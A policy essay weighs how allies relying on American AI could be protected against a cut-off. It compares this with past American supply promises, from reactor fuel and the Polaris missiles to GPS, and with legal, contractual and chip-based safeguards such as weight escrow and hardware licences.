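A government could privately decide never to honour its nuclear guarantee, and the ally might lose nothing and not find out until somebody attacked. An AI cut-off stops people's work within minutes, and every other ally can see it. This publicity makes a complete cut-off politically harder and therefore less likely. It offers less protection against a gradual reduction, because an ally may not know whether a model is slow only because the servers are busy, and may not know whether American agencies are using a better version.

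An ally can accept a less reliable promise for AI than for nuclear protection, provided that it has an alternative. If it loses a model for 18 days, it can complain, find another supplier and reconsider its policy, but if it loses its protector in a war, it may not be able to recover.

West Germany's civil nuclear programme was growing, and American analysts thought in 1963 that large reactors and plutonium extraction plants would bring the country to the threshold of a weapons capability. Payne describes how the debate over a German bomb has reopened, more than fifty years after the country signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An ally that had given up its own AI under a cap could also change its mind, but it would first have to obtain the chips.

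## What became of earlier American promises of supply?

Unlike a nuclear umbrella, an access guarantee would oblige the United States to keep delivering AI and computing power year after year. The United States has made promises of continuing supply before. Partners have relied on American reactor fuel, missiles and navigation satellites instead of systems they might have built themselves, and later had reason to doubt the supply.

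### Fuel for other countries' reactors

Most power reactors run on enriched uranium. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction. A typical reactor uses fuel with 2 to 3 percent, and a bomb needs more than 90 percent. A country that can enrich uranium for electricity could also enrich it for weapons, so the US government had reasons beyond profit to sell enrichment services abroad.

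Atoms for Peace, the policy Eisenhower announced in 1953, led the United States to sell uranium enrichment to foreign utilities. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a foreign government first signed an Agreement for Cooperation with the United States. Its utilities could then buy enrichment from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which owned three plants built for the American weapons programme.

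The terms were generous. According to a 1975 report by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, the AEC's policy was to assure fuel for each reactor's expected working life, at essentially the same prices and on the same conditions as for American utilities. The agreements also gave foreign countries "equitable access" to American enrichment capacity, which officials had told Congress and foreign governments meant first come, first served. No other country was yet selling enrichment abroad on a large scale. The promise allowed Japan, West Germany and Spain to order reactors without having their own enrichment industries.

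### The order book closes

The promise of equitable access did not specify an amount, and the three plants had limited capacity to enrich uranium. In May 1973 the AEC began requiring customers to sign contracts eight years before their first delivery and to commit for at least ten years, so that it could plan new capacity around firm orders. Customers who wanted first deliveries between July 1978 and June 1982 had to sign by 30 June 1974.

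At the end of May 1974 the AEC's Brussels office expected European requests for only seven reactors, but a month later it had received requests for 33. The oil crisis had sped up nuclear programmes, especially in France. GAO also suggests that utilities had begun to doubt whether two planned European enrichment ventures, Urenco and Eurodif, would produce enough fuel in time.

The Atomic Energy Commission estimated that its plants could supply reactors with a combined capacity of about 290,000 megawatts, or 320,000 if it ran the plants differently. Signed contracts and pending requests came to 364,000 megawatts. The commission suspended the signing of new contracts in June. "We closed the order book," an official later recalled in a transcript held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

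The AEC's chair, Dixy Lee Ray, told Congress on 25 June that she expected to use what was left to serve all the remaining American utilities and to meet presidential commitments and older treaty obligations (Ray, 1974, *Opening Statement*). A substantial number of foreign requests would go unmet. She called the service an "extraordinary and unique bargain", because by law the AEC could charge only enough to recover its costs, and its plants dated from the 1940s and 1950s. She saw little value in seeking foreign sales at such prices. The Nixon administration wanted private companies to build the next plants, but none had made a firm commitment.

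If contracts had been allocated first come, first served, western Europe would have received one firm contract for its 33 requests and Japan 25 for its 27. Officials decided this was unfair and moved five contracts from Japan to France, West Germany and Spain, and a sixth to Puerto Rico, whose utility was the only American customer that would have missed out. All 15 pending American requests got firm contracts, as did 33 of the 78 foreign ones. The other 45 got conditional contracts, which would take effect only if American regulators approved recycled plutonium as reactor fuel.

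Some customers were treated better than their place in the queue required. The AEC signed provisional contracts for reactors in Egypt, Israel and Iran while signing was suspended for everyone else, because Nixon had promised them. Mexico got firm contracts, although its place in the order of application would have given it only conditional ones. Washington had already signed supply agreements with Mexico and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for two named reactors, and officials treated these as a prior commitment. Countries that had only the general promise of equitable access had to wait for officials to decide what that promise meant.

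On 6 August 1974 Nixon assured the 45 conditional customers that the United States would supply their fuel in any event. He announced his resignation two days later, and GAO doubted that his successors could easily keep the promise. A new enrichment plant would take about eight years to build, and the government's stockpile could fill the gap only temporarily.

Existing customers were much better off. The AEC had already signed contracts for 99 foreign reactors, and those contracts stayed in force when it stopped taking new orders. Ray told Congress that the stockpile removed the risk of a shortage. The closure mainly hurt governments planning reactors for the 1980s that had assumed they could buy American fuel when they needed it. The closure is the closest precedent for access under an output cap, because demand had outgrown a fixed capacity and the supplier gave priority to American utilities.

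### New conditions on old agreements

India tested a nuclear explosive in May 1974. By the summer of 1976, the Ford administration could no longer deny that India might have used American-supplied materials in the test, according to *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”* (Sarkar 2019). Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which sought to tighten the criteria for nuclear cooperation and reshape the fuel cycle, according to *Looking Back* (Squassoni 2008). The act denied American fuel to countries that did not accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities (full-scope safeguards), even if they already had supply agreements.

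India had such an agreement for its Tarapur nuclear power station, near Bombay, which dated from 1963 and ran for 30 years. Prime Minister Morarji Desai told the Indian Parliament in March 1978 that it obliged the United States to make available all the enriched uranium Tarapur needed. India's other nuclear power stations had different designs that did not use enriched uranium, so only Tarapur depended on the American promise.

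Even before the act passed, a 7.6-tonne consignment due in September 1977 was late. Desai told the Indian Parliament (1978) that it was delayed because Congress was still considering the bill. President Jimmy Carter had told the same parliament in January 1978 that the shipments would go ahead. His administration recommended an export licence, but the NRC, an independent regulator, postponed its decision. In a later joint statement with Desai, Carter promised to make every effort "consistent with American law".

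Carter's administration still favoured supply, and he lobbied Congress for the sale, according to ThePrint. Congress argued fiercely over two overdue deliveries in 1980, and people on both sides complained of "nuclear blackmail", The Christian Science Monitor's *India, US likely to part ways on nuclear accord* reported the following year. By then the two governments were preparing to discuss ending the agreement. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, reminded members of Parliament that the agreement had a 30-year term, according to the Indian Parliament's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981). He also told them that Tarapur would keep running without American deliveries, because Indian scientists had successfully tested a domestically made mixed-oxide fuel. French fuel arrived in May 1983.

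India and Congress both had serious arguments. India had a written agreement with a fixed term, while Congress objected that India had exploded a nuclear device and would not open all its facilities to inspectors. Other buyers had reason to worry because a president who wanted to keep the promise, and had repeated it in India's parliament, could not get the fuel shipped on time. Congress and an independent regulator, neither of which had made the promise, also had a say in the shipments.

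The United States later changed its policy toward India. A December 2006 law let the president exempt a new nuclear agreement with India from several requirements of American law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. By then India had carried out further nuclear tests, and it still had not accepted full-scope safeguards.

### Customers who left before anyone refused them

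West Germany had not provoked the 1978 act. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspection of its nuclear facilities, but its utilities began to cancel American contracts. In May 1979 the Department of Energy (1979), which had taken over the AEC's enrichment business, wrote to the NRC about the losses. One utility had ended its contract for the Philippsburg-2 reactor in February, and a contract for Biblis-A ended in April. The department expected to lose two more contracts, for reactors that had been running for seven years and still needed fuel.

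The Philippsburg utility worried that, under the new law, nobody could be certain when an export licence would come. It had no complaint about the department's quality or production schedule, and no one had refused it a licence, but it could avoid the risk by buying from Urenco. The department proposed a licence that would always cover the next five years of deliveries, the same period for which customers had to state their needs. This might have solved the problem, but customers had already started to leave. The department had only just begun accepting new contracts again, after five years in which it could accept none.

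The two European ventures, Urenco (owned by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany) and the French-led Eurodif, were now real competitors. Both were making firm plans before the AEC suspended contract signing, so American unreliability did not create them. GAO lists those plans among the reasons for Europe's early lack of interest in American contracts. It judged that the end of long-term contracting, along with the lack of any private plant, "may have further encouraged" foreign suppliers.

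GAO also warned, correctly, that the United States would lose influence over other countries' nuclear policies if they could buy fuel elsewhere. As long as foreign utilities depended on American fuel, Washington could attach conditions to it. When it tightened those conditions in 1978, some of the customers it most wanted to keep could turn to Urenco, a supplier it did not control. At the end of 2024, Urenco had orders worth €18.7 billion, some extending into the 2040s.

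### A reserve of last resort

The IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan is another way to address the fear of a cut-off, because its fuel already exists and an international body decides when to release it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, pledged $50 million in 2006 if others would provide $100 million, according to the Arms Control Association. The European Union, Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Norway, the United Arab Emirates and the United States contributed the rest. The IAEA's board approved the bank in 2010, and deliveries in October and December 2019 filled it.

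It is small. Jawerth, in *Fully Stocked and Operational*, gives its stock as 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, typically enough to fill the core of one large reactor or refuel it three times. The world had about 440 power reactors in 2021. The IAEA's director general may release fuel only if the request meets all of these conditions, set out by the IAEA:

- exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant
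- the country cannot get fuel from the market, another government or anyone else
- the IAEA's latest safeguards report found that the country had not diverted declared nuclear material
- the IAEA's board is not considering any safeguards problem there
- the country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement that covers the fuel supplied

The country must also use the fuel only to generate power and pay the full cost of restocking the bank. The bank therefore insures against losing a supplier but not against high prices.

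Delivery would also depend on other governments. The IAEA negotiated transit agreements with Russia and China to move fuel to and from the site. The first French shipment went by sea to Russia and then by train, and took more than four weeks. A country that had lost its supply because of a dispute with Russia might need Russian or Chinese cooperation to receive replacement fuel.

The bank would not have solved the disputes of the 1970s. India did not have the comprehensive safeguards agreement that the bank requires. The West German utilities could buy from Urenco, so they would not have qualified for a supply meant as a last resort. The 45 customers with conditional contracts in 1974 each wanted at least ten years of fuel, but the bank's reserve could fill only one reactor.

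No country is publicly known to have drawn on the bank. This is weak evidence of failure, because the IAEA's secretariat described the bank as "designed to be used rarely". A country that lost its supply would also have other options, since Russia keeps a similar reserve at Angarsk, the United States has its own, and Britain offers a guarantee that it will not interrupt enrichment contracts.

No country is known to have given up enrichment because of the IAEA's fuel bank. The United Arab Emirates, one of the bank's donors, renounced enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States, before the IAEA's board approved the project. The bank does not require countries to give up enrichment, and the IAEA states that its existence does not affect members' rights to develop their own fuel facilities. The bank is therefore an example of how to make supply safer, but it is not evidence of whether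 safer supply would persuade a country to abandon a national programme.

### Britain loses a missile and gains another

Britain gave up Blue Streak, its own ballistic missile, in exchange for an American promise. The missile was designed for fixed sites on land. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, told Kennedy in December 1962 that it had cost about £60 million (National Security Archive, 1962). The sites would have had to be near towns on a small, crowded island. Macmillan had told Eisenhower that Britain would drop Blue Streak if it could get something else.

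The alternative was Skybolt, an air-launched American missile that would have kept Britain's V-bombers useful for longer. Eisenhower and Macmillan discussed the offer without aides at Camp David in March 1960, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Files*. In *Memorandum From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, Macmillan thanked the president for his willingness to help and was glad that Eisenhower had confirmed the wording of an announcement, due within weeks, about Blue Streak. Britain then cancelled Blue Streak.

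The written offer was heavily qualified. In *Memorandum From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Macmillan*, Eisenhower agreed to sell Skybolt missiles from 1965, without warheads, "subject only to US priorities" and only if development succeeded. A later memorandum between the two defence ministers said Washington would make "every reasonable effort" to finish the missile. Britain intended to order about a hundred. Macmillan had also agreed to let American submarines use Holy Loch in Scotland. Macmillan told Kennedy that he was relying on a "gentlemen's understanding" rather than the terms of the agreement.

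In December 1962 Kennedy cancelled the Skybolt missile for American use because it was late and over budget and the United States had other weapons. According to *The Skybolt Missile Cancellation* (1995), a Virginia Tech thesis, Macmillan's government accused him of trying to end Britain's independent deterrent, while Washington insisted that its reasons were only technical and financial. Whatever its motive, the United States could leave Britain without the missile and still keep to the written terms, because Eisenhower had made the sale depend on the missile's success.

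The two leaders met in Nassau that month. Kennedy offered to continue developing Skybolt if Britain paid half the remaining cost, and he also suggested Hound Dog, another air-launched missile. Macmillan turned both down and asked for Polaris, a missile launched from submerged submarines. Kennedy agreed to supply it "on a continuing basis", according to the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*. Britain would build the submarines and the warheads. It would assign these forces to NATO, except where its government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake.

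### Why the Polaris promise lasted

The contract that followed was much firmer than the Skybolt offer. Under the UK Government's *Polaris Sales Agreement* (1963), the United States "shall provide" missiles, equipment and services in whatever quantities Britain "may from time to time require", on delivery schedules to be agreed by both sides. The agreement has no article on termination.

It also tied British orders to American ones. The US government had to buy Britain's missiles on the same contract terms as its own, and manufacturers had to build them to the same standards on existing American production lines. Britain paid the common contract price plus 5 percent towards research. It received operating and maintenance manuals and, where necessary, the documents needed to make repair parts. Officials from both countries were to meet about every three months and send their governments a joint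 report each year, so both governments would learn of delivery problems early.

Britain and the United States kept the Polaris Sales Agreement when Britain moved to the Trident missile. The UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1983) provided that "Polaris" would be read as "Trident II" and set a contribution of $116 million towards research. The Dreadnought Alliance's *60th Anniversary of the Polaris Sales Agreement* (2023) marked six decades of supply.

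British officials did not think that the wording alone had achieved this. *UK Nuclear Defence Policy and Weapons Plan 1987* (Stewart, 2024) reproduces a defence ministry memo on two questions that an ally relying on American AI would also ask: what was the United States obliged to keep supplying, and how easily could it stop? The official who wrote the memo judged that the obligations on missiles were as tight as Britain could reasonably expect. But he could not guarantee that Washington would continue the arrangement if it thought its own interests were suffering or Britain's capabilities were insufficient. A separate 1958 agreement covered nuclear information, and either side could end it with a year's notice. The Americans had fully honoured later additions to that agreement, even though these were not contractual.

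The shared production line probably mattered more. The United States cancelled Skybolt when it no longer wanted the missile for its own bombers. But the US Navy relied on Polaris and then Trident, so the factories, spare parts and engineers that Britain needed would exist anyway, and supplying a few extra missiles cost Washington little.

Britain also kept enough nuclear skill to be a useful partner. The ministry's memo records that when Britain stopped nuclear testing between 1963 and 1971, the United States withdrew all but basic technical help, then restored the rest as British work resumed. Britain then showed that it could complete a warhead system called Chevaline on its own and demonstrated advanced warhead designs in underground tests. The official called these achievements the "key to unlock" American cooperation on the nuclear parts of Trident. The United States had also cut off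 nuclear help after the Second World War and resumed it in the 1950s, once Britain had developed its own technology, according to The Straits Times commentary on the June 2026 suspension.

The United States kept supplying Britain while continuing to put pressure on it. Drawing on government files, the historian Suzanne Doyle argues in *The United States Sale of Trident to Britain* that the Carter and Reagan administrations both used the Trident sales to influence British defence policy. Reagan's White House had reason to sell, because it wanted stronger Western forces against the Soviet Union. Yet Doyle writes in *A Foregone Conclusion* that American officials drove a hard bargain, and that Thatcher's government deliberated until the last day of negotiations. In its memo, the ministry concedes that Britain had little to bargain with. Britain had recently lent the United States some tritium,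 a material used in warheads, but the amount was a tiny share of what the Americans needed.

### A free signal that Europe still wanted to replace

The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), which anyone with a receiver can use for free. Until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so that positions could be off by up to 100 metres, while American forces had a more accurate one. President Bill Clinton ended the practice, and in 2007 the government announced that its next generation of satellites would not have the feature.

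European governments approved the development of their own system, Galileo, in March 2002, almost two years after the GPS signal had improved. They did not want aircraft, telephone networks and emergency services to depend on a signal that a foreign military controlled. Galileo did not begin initial services until December 2016. Europeans kept using GPS in the meantime, and Washington never cut them off. Many receivers now use both systems.

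Reliable GPS service therefore did not remove the demand for a national alternative, much as de Gaulle wanted French weapons even though he considered American ones essential. The GPS promise was also easy to keep, because an additional receiver does not reduce service to the others. Uranium enrichment capacity, by contrast, was scarce in 1974, so supplying fuel for one country's reactor left less for other countries.

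### Which promises held?

| Promise | Written terms | Stock in the partner's hands | Other suppliers | American interest in the partner's capability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment for new reactors | "Equitable access", no stated amount | Possible, since fuel can be stored | Few in 1974, more by 1979 | Export income and influence | Five years without new contracts |
| Tarapur fuel | All the fuel for one station for 30 years | Not enough to make late deliveries harmless | France, and fuel made in India | Weaker after the 1974 test | Delayed, then replaced |
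| Skybolt | Subject to US priorities and successful development | None | Other American missiles | Moderate, but the US no longer needed Skybolt | Cancelled |
| Polaris and Trident | A continuing duty to supply | Missiles, spares and manuals | None comparable | Strong, since British forces served NATO | Still in force |
| GPS | Published US policy | None | Galileo from 2016 | Civilian and allied use | Maintained and improved |

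There are too few cases to measure how much each of these factors mattered. Written terms helped most when Washington had to choose between customers. Mexico got firm contracts in 1974 because it had agreements for named reactors, while countries relying on "equitable access" competed for what remained. India's terms were at least as specific, but they did not protect it once Congress had decided that its nuclear programme was a danger, because a later American law could override an earlier promise, however carefully worded.

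Partners that held stocks had time to negotiate if supply was interrupted. Ray pointed out that enriched uranium does not deteriorate, so a utility could store years of fuel and keep its reactor running during negotiations. Britain's missiles and manuals likewise gave it time to negotiate while keeping its submarines in service. GPS users had nothing to store, and a ministry that used an American model over the internet would also have nothing to store.

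Other suppliers did more to protect customers when American supply failed than to prevent it from failing. West German reactors kept running because Urenco could fuel them, and India could turn to France and its own laboratories. Competition may also have improved American behaviour, since the Department of Energy proposed longer licences after it started losing business. But work on these alternatives had to begin years earlier, while American supply still looked dependable.

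American interest is the explanation that best fits the outcomes, although it is easiest to recognise in hindsight. The United States kept supplying the missile it was also buying for itself, and it shared most with Britain when Britain could do more alone. An ally that closed its AI programme in return for access would give up the sort of capability that helped Britain keep American support.

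## What could make a guarantee hard to withdraw?

An ally could lose access to American AI in three ways. The US government might use access as leverage in a policy dispute, for example over trade or technology regulation. It might issue an emergency order on security grounds, as it did on 12 June. The provider might also retire a model, raise its price or drop a customer for its own reasons. A safeguard that works against one threat may not protect against another, and hardly any safeguards have been tried for AI.

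### Rules for the kill switch

*The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for legal assurances. It distinguishes two powers that foreign governments often confuse. Washington can use sanctions or export controls to make an American company stop serving someone (the "kill switch"), and it can make the company hand over data or help with surveillance (the "long arm").

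Under his rules, Washington could cut off an ally only for specific reasons, such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users, stealing model weights or a serious security breach. It would also have to follow a set procedure:

- give notice, and a chance to fix the problem
- state which legal authority it is using, so that nobody can pass the cut-off off as the company's own decision
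- move faster only in narrowly defined emergencies
- try lesser steps first, such as slower service or a supervised handover
- keep essential public services such as health care running even during a full cut-off

If the problem lay in a model rather than a particular customer, officials would have to choose the narrowest restriction that worked and justify its breadth. Under this rule, Washington could have responded quickly in June to the reported flaw in Fable 5, but it would have had to explain why its response covered every foreigner, and British hospitals should have kept their service.

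The protection would cover only allies and trusted partners that met their own security commitments, and only systems whose failure would affect the public. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) proposes a similar exchange. Allies with better access would accept common cybersecurity standards, report incidents and limit onward transfers. In return, they would know what determined their level of access and when Washington could reduce it.

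Chavez argues that these limits would serve American interests too, because allies will build digital infrastructure anyway, and each visible cut-off gives them another reason to build it without American technology. The European Union (EU) is still writing its rules on foreign cloud and AI services, and its biggest investments are only plans, so he thinks an assurance given now could influence both.

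He concedes that Washington cannot promise never to use either power. He made the same point in June in Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, writing that "an assurance is not a guarantee". In his view, the United States should not have to keep supplying a country that becomes an adversary or uses American technology against American interests. He admitted he did not know how allies would react to this caveat. An ally that had closed its own AI programme would have to trust every future administration to apply it fairly.

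### Promises, statutes and treaties

A promise by the president or a department is the quickest kind of assurance to give, and the United Arab Emirates has one. At a meeting in March 2026, American officials called their commitments under a bilateral AI agreement "ironclad", according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*. The commitments include continued access to American AI chips, provided the Emirates can show that they are secure. Chavez notes that the promise is not a law, though breaking such a public promise without a compelling reason would harm Washington. Even so, the commitments did not rule out the new licence requirement in November.

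A standing licence exception would be more precise. The Commerce Department uses such exceptions to let companies export certain items to certain buyers without applying each time. An exception for allied users of hosted models would approve ordinary access in advance. But the department could withdraw it, and existing rules already let the department revoke an individual licence "in whole or in part, without notice". An exception would have helped in June only if it had prevented the department from overriding it with a letter to one company.

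A guarantee written into statute would be harder to withdraw than one made by executive order, which a new president can cancel on the first day, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's order on AI. Chavez wants successful assurances to move into law because the sanctions and export-control powers they restrain are already there. Only Congress can repeal those laws, so an assurance made only by executive order could end while the powers remained.

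Congress could still change its mind, as it did about nuclear fuel in 1978. A president could also look for a legal power that the statute didn't limit. Chavez adds that a law protecting the rules must also protect the people who apply them, since a president who can replace the adjudicators may not need to change the rules.

Rasser proposes an agency that could fill part of this gap. Congress would create it to review the security risks of frontier models and give it emergency powers designed for that purpose, with remedies proportionate to the risk. It would have safeguards against capture by industry or politicians, and a path towards mutual recognition with allies. If that meant accepting each other's test results, an allied institute could challenge a weak security claim with evidence that the US government had already agreed to take seriously. The agency could still misjudge an emergency,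 but it would have a procedure for examining the claim before shutting off a model worldwide.

A treaty would make the guarantee an obligation to another country, and could require months of notice before either side withdrew. But American courts apply a later act of Congress over an earlier treaty when the two conflict, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a Senate vote. A security exception that let each side judge its own security needs could also cover almost any suspension that officials were willing to defend as necessary.

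All of these instruments work best against formal decisions, but in autumn 2026 Britain lost early access to models through a less formal request. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) before release, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The request may explain why the institute did not get Mythos 5.1. The administration dropped it in October after British lobbying.

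Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, was confident that testing would resume. But when asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The next day, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not published its framework for new models, so it was unclear whether it barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A guarantee that restrained only export-control orders would not have protected AISI.

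### Equal treatment for Canadians

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, wants Canada to seek a legal assurance of equal treatment in its trade talks with the United States. American officials would have to judge Canadian firms by the same security requirements as American ones and could not exclude anyone for their nationality. Canada has an opportunity to ask for this because the United States confirmed in July 2026 that it would not renew its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, which could lead to years of negotiation.

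On 26 June, officials restored Mythos 5 to American firms but not to equally secure Canadian ones. The clause would forbid this, so American companies that used their influence in Washington to regain access to a model would also help those Canadian firms regain it.

But equal treatment doesn't guarantee any access. Washington could withdraw a model from everyone without breaching the clause, or set a security requirement that few foreigners could meet, such as an American clearance. The existing trade agreement also lets each country take measures it considers necessary for its essential security. Unless negotiators narrowed that exception for AI, Washington could invoke it in the kind of case that worries Geist.

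If Canada cannot get equal treatment, Geist would settle for access ahead of other allies. He points to shared intelligence and the joint defence of North America as reasons for Washington to agree. As a general model this has a problem, since allies cannot all be first. Under an output cap, earlier access for Canada could mean less computing time for Japan or the Netherlands.

### What a contract can do

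Contracts are most useful when the provider itself decides to withdraw access. They can fix a price, a volume of computing time and a notice period before the company retires a model, with damages if it fails to deliver. Without such terms, the customer depends on the company's discretion. Chavez notes, for example, that SpaceX limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service without any order from Washington.

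A contract offers much less protection against the government, because a sanctions order overrides it. Chavez cites the International Criminal Court, whose prosecutor, Karim Khan, reportedly lost his Microsoft-hosted email after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. It later corrected this testimony, after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely.

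Damages would not solve this problem, because a provider would probably refuse liability for obeying its own government, and money cannot restore a hospital's service. The US government could also sign the contract and agree to pay compensation, which would at least give officials a reason to consider the cost before withdrawing access.

Chavez suggests starting with deals under the American AI Exports Program, where both the government and the companies would accept binding terms. The companies would have to provide access logs, continuity plans and the right to move to another supplier. They already sell most of these features, but under the deal they could not withdraw them at will. According to Chavez, several companies raised concerns about a possible American cut-off when the Commerce Department asked industry for advice on the programme. The sellers therefore have some interest in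 these assurances too.

### Chips and weights at home

Chips on allied soil would give an ally time to negotiate, as stocks of fuel and missiles did in earlier disputes. But some advocates of limits on AI want to keep chips in fewer hands. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends limiting direct sales to small buyers and promoting remote access to large data centres, so that governments can track the hardware. It also favours chips that work only if they can securely prove their location.

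A large, inspected data centre in an allied country could satisfy both aims, since inspectors need to know where the chips are but do not need them to be in America. The location requirement is more of a problem, because whoever decides which locations are allowed could stop the chips from working.

A reserve stock would also help, but chips go out of date in storage, and under a cap there would be a buyer for every idle one. It might be better for an ally to rent out its reserve in normal times, with a right to take the machines back in an emergency. Like the nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan, the reserve would cover an interruption but could not replace regular supply.

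A country with its own chips also needs a model to run on them. A domestic company could operate a copy of the American model inside the country. Alternatively, a third party could hold the model's weights in escrow and release them if a stated event occurs, such as a suspension of more than 30 days. The third party would have to receive the weights before any dispute, because an export order could block a later transfer. It would also need to be outside American control, and the contract would have to specify who decides whether the event has occurred.

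The nearest commercial precedent is Microsoft's commitment to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if the company had to stop its service. No developer is publicly known to have put the weights of a frontier model in escrow for a foreign government.

Portability means that a customer can move its data and applications to another supplier. It is cheap to arrange in advance and protects the customer if a company proves unreliable. It would protect against an American order to cut off access only if the other supplier were outside American control. Under an output cap, that supplier would also need spare chips.

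Even a government that held the chips and the weights would need American updates, because software flaws require repairs and a model gradually falls behind newer ones. An older model may be acceptable for essential services, such as helping to run a hospital, but it is much less acceptable for defending a network against attackers who have a newer one. A useful escrow agreement would therefore have to cover the tools and documentation for maintaining the model, and require the developer to deposit new versions as it released them.

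### The long reach of the CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act applies even to locally hosted data if an American company controls it. Chavez notes that Microsoft, in its report for the second half of 2025, disclosed that it had handed over business content belonging to a European customer. The act does not give Washington the power to switch off a service, so a government that fears only interruption has less reason to worry about it.

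Customer-held encryption keys offer only partial protection, because a model has to process a question in readable form. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by protecting data inside the chip while the model answers questions, but does not yet eliminate it.

Chavez considers a domestically controlled operator the strongest protection for the most sensitive work. American companies have moved partway toward this. Amazon's European cloud has staff who live in the EU, and Google offers a version of its cloud with no outside connection. Chavez also wants Washington to request data from a foreign ministry or hospital directly, or through its government, before demanding it from an American provider. The customer would then know about the request and could challenge it. American agreements with Britain and Australia on cross-border data requests already offer a basis for such rules.

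### A promise built into the chip

An ally that uses a hosted model risks being cut off, but a developer that hands over the model's weights instead risks having them stolen. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that could reduce both risks. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second "guarantee processor" that would check everything going in and out.

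To share a model, a developer would encrypt the weights so that only particular chips could read them. The guarantee processor would prove to the developer that those chips would run the model only with its safeguards and never release the weights. It would also keep the ally's questions private. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip. Petrie and colleagues say this could give another state "irrevocable private black box access" to a leading model. The ally could keep using the model but could not copy it, alter it or see how it worked.

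Parts of this already exist. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, worked with the startup Mithril Security on a proof of concept that used security features in existing hardware to lease a valuable, confidential model to an untrusted customer. But this is still far from a device that two governments would trust in a serious dispute.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers several routes, including new chip designs, retrofitted hardware and changes to firmware, the basic software built into a device. In a joint report with colleagues, Petrie and Aarne expect high physical security and sophisticated checks to take several years, and warn that early versions may be less secure.

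*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and classes these devices as "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. It cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or about five and a half to eight years in total. An output cap could slow their spread, because fewer new chips would be replacing old ones.

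Keeping a model's weights secret is also harder than enforcing a limit on training. Ansari argues that even a state with specialised laboratories could not economically open and alter thousands of chips one by one. But Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that extracting a powerful model might require compromising only one device. Washington might therefore trust the chips to stop an ally from training a forbidden model long before it trusted them to protect the weights.

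The ally would also need assurance that the supplier had not built in a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie propose open designs, joint inspection of factories and random tests of finished devices. If a factory slipped in 1,000 compromised devices and inspectors tested one device in 1,000 at random, they would have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of testing at least one compromised device, though the test would still have to reveal the flaw. Two states that did not trust each other could each supply a guarantee processor, and the chip would work only when both processors agreed.

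### Who would hold the keys?

The same hardware could make a cut-off easier. Petrie and colleagues describe operating licences, digital permissions that expire unless an authority renews them. They consider this the only reliable remote off switch, because a chip's owner could block a shutdown command but could not forge a renewal. An ally with thousands of such chips at home could lose the use of them all if Washington alone issued the licences.

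Who can stop the chip depends on whose signatures it requires. If every member of a group has to sign, any one of them can stop it, whereas if one signature is enough, they would all have to refuse. An ally would be safest if its own signature were enough, but then it could also license training that the cap agreement prohibited.

A baseline ruleset might resolve this conflict. The chip would always allow certain work, such as running an approved model, and would require a licence for anything else. The ally would keep its promised access, and other governments could still refuse permission for a large training run. The approved model would have to be stored in the ally's country, because the ally could not use its permission to run the model without a copy.

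Permanence appeals to the ally but is a drawback for the developer. Petrie and colleagues concede that a baseline is hard to correct later, and that people may discover a model's dangers only long after its release. If officials found a serious flaw like the one reported in Fable 5, they could not withdraw the permission. Washington might accept this for an older model with a good safety record, but would probably resist it for the newest one.

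Required firmware updates are another way to withdraw access. A chip could be designed to stop working if its owner failed to install an update every three months, for example. If only an American company could sign the updates, it could disable the chips by not signing the next one. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because many states would not accept one government's control of the switch. People have suggested dividing that control among several countries, but nobody has designed the arrangement in detail.

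### Leverage from the supply chain

An ally can also protect itself by having something the United States needs. The founding declaration of Pax Silica says its members will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. Chavez thinks the coalition's structure offers more protection than this wording does. If partners make essential parts of the system, keeping it running becomes a shared problem, whereas customers who buy a finished American package depend on decisions in Washington.

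The Netherlands has leverage through ASML's lithography machines, and Taiwan has it through TSMC's factories. But Chicago Policy Review warns that the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the more pressure Washington feels to build a replacement at home. The leverage is also more useful in a long dispute than against an emergency order. Washington can have a hosted model switched off within hours, whereas a halt in deliveries of chips or machines would take months to hurt American AI companies and would cost the ally's own companies money from the start.

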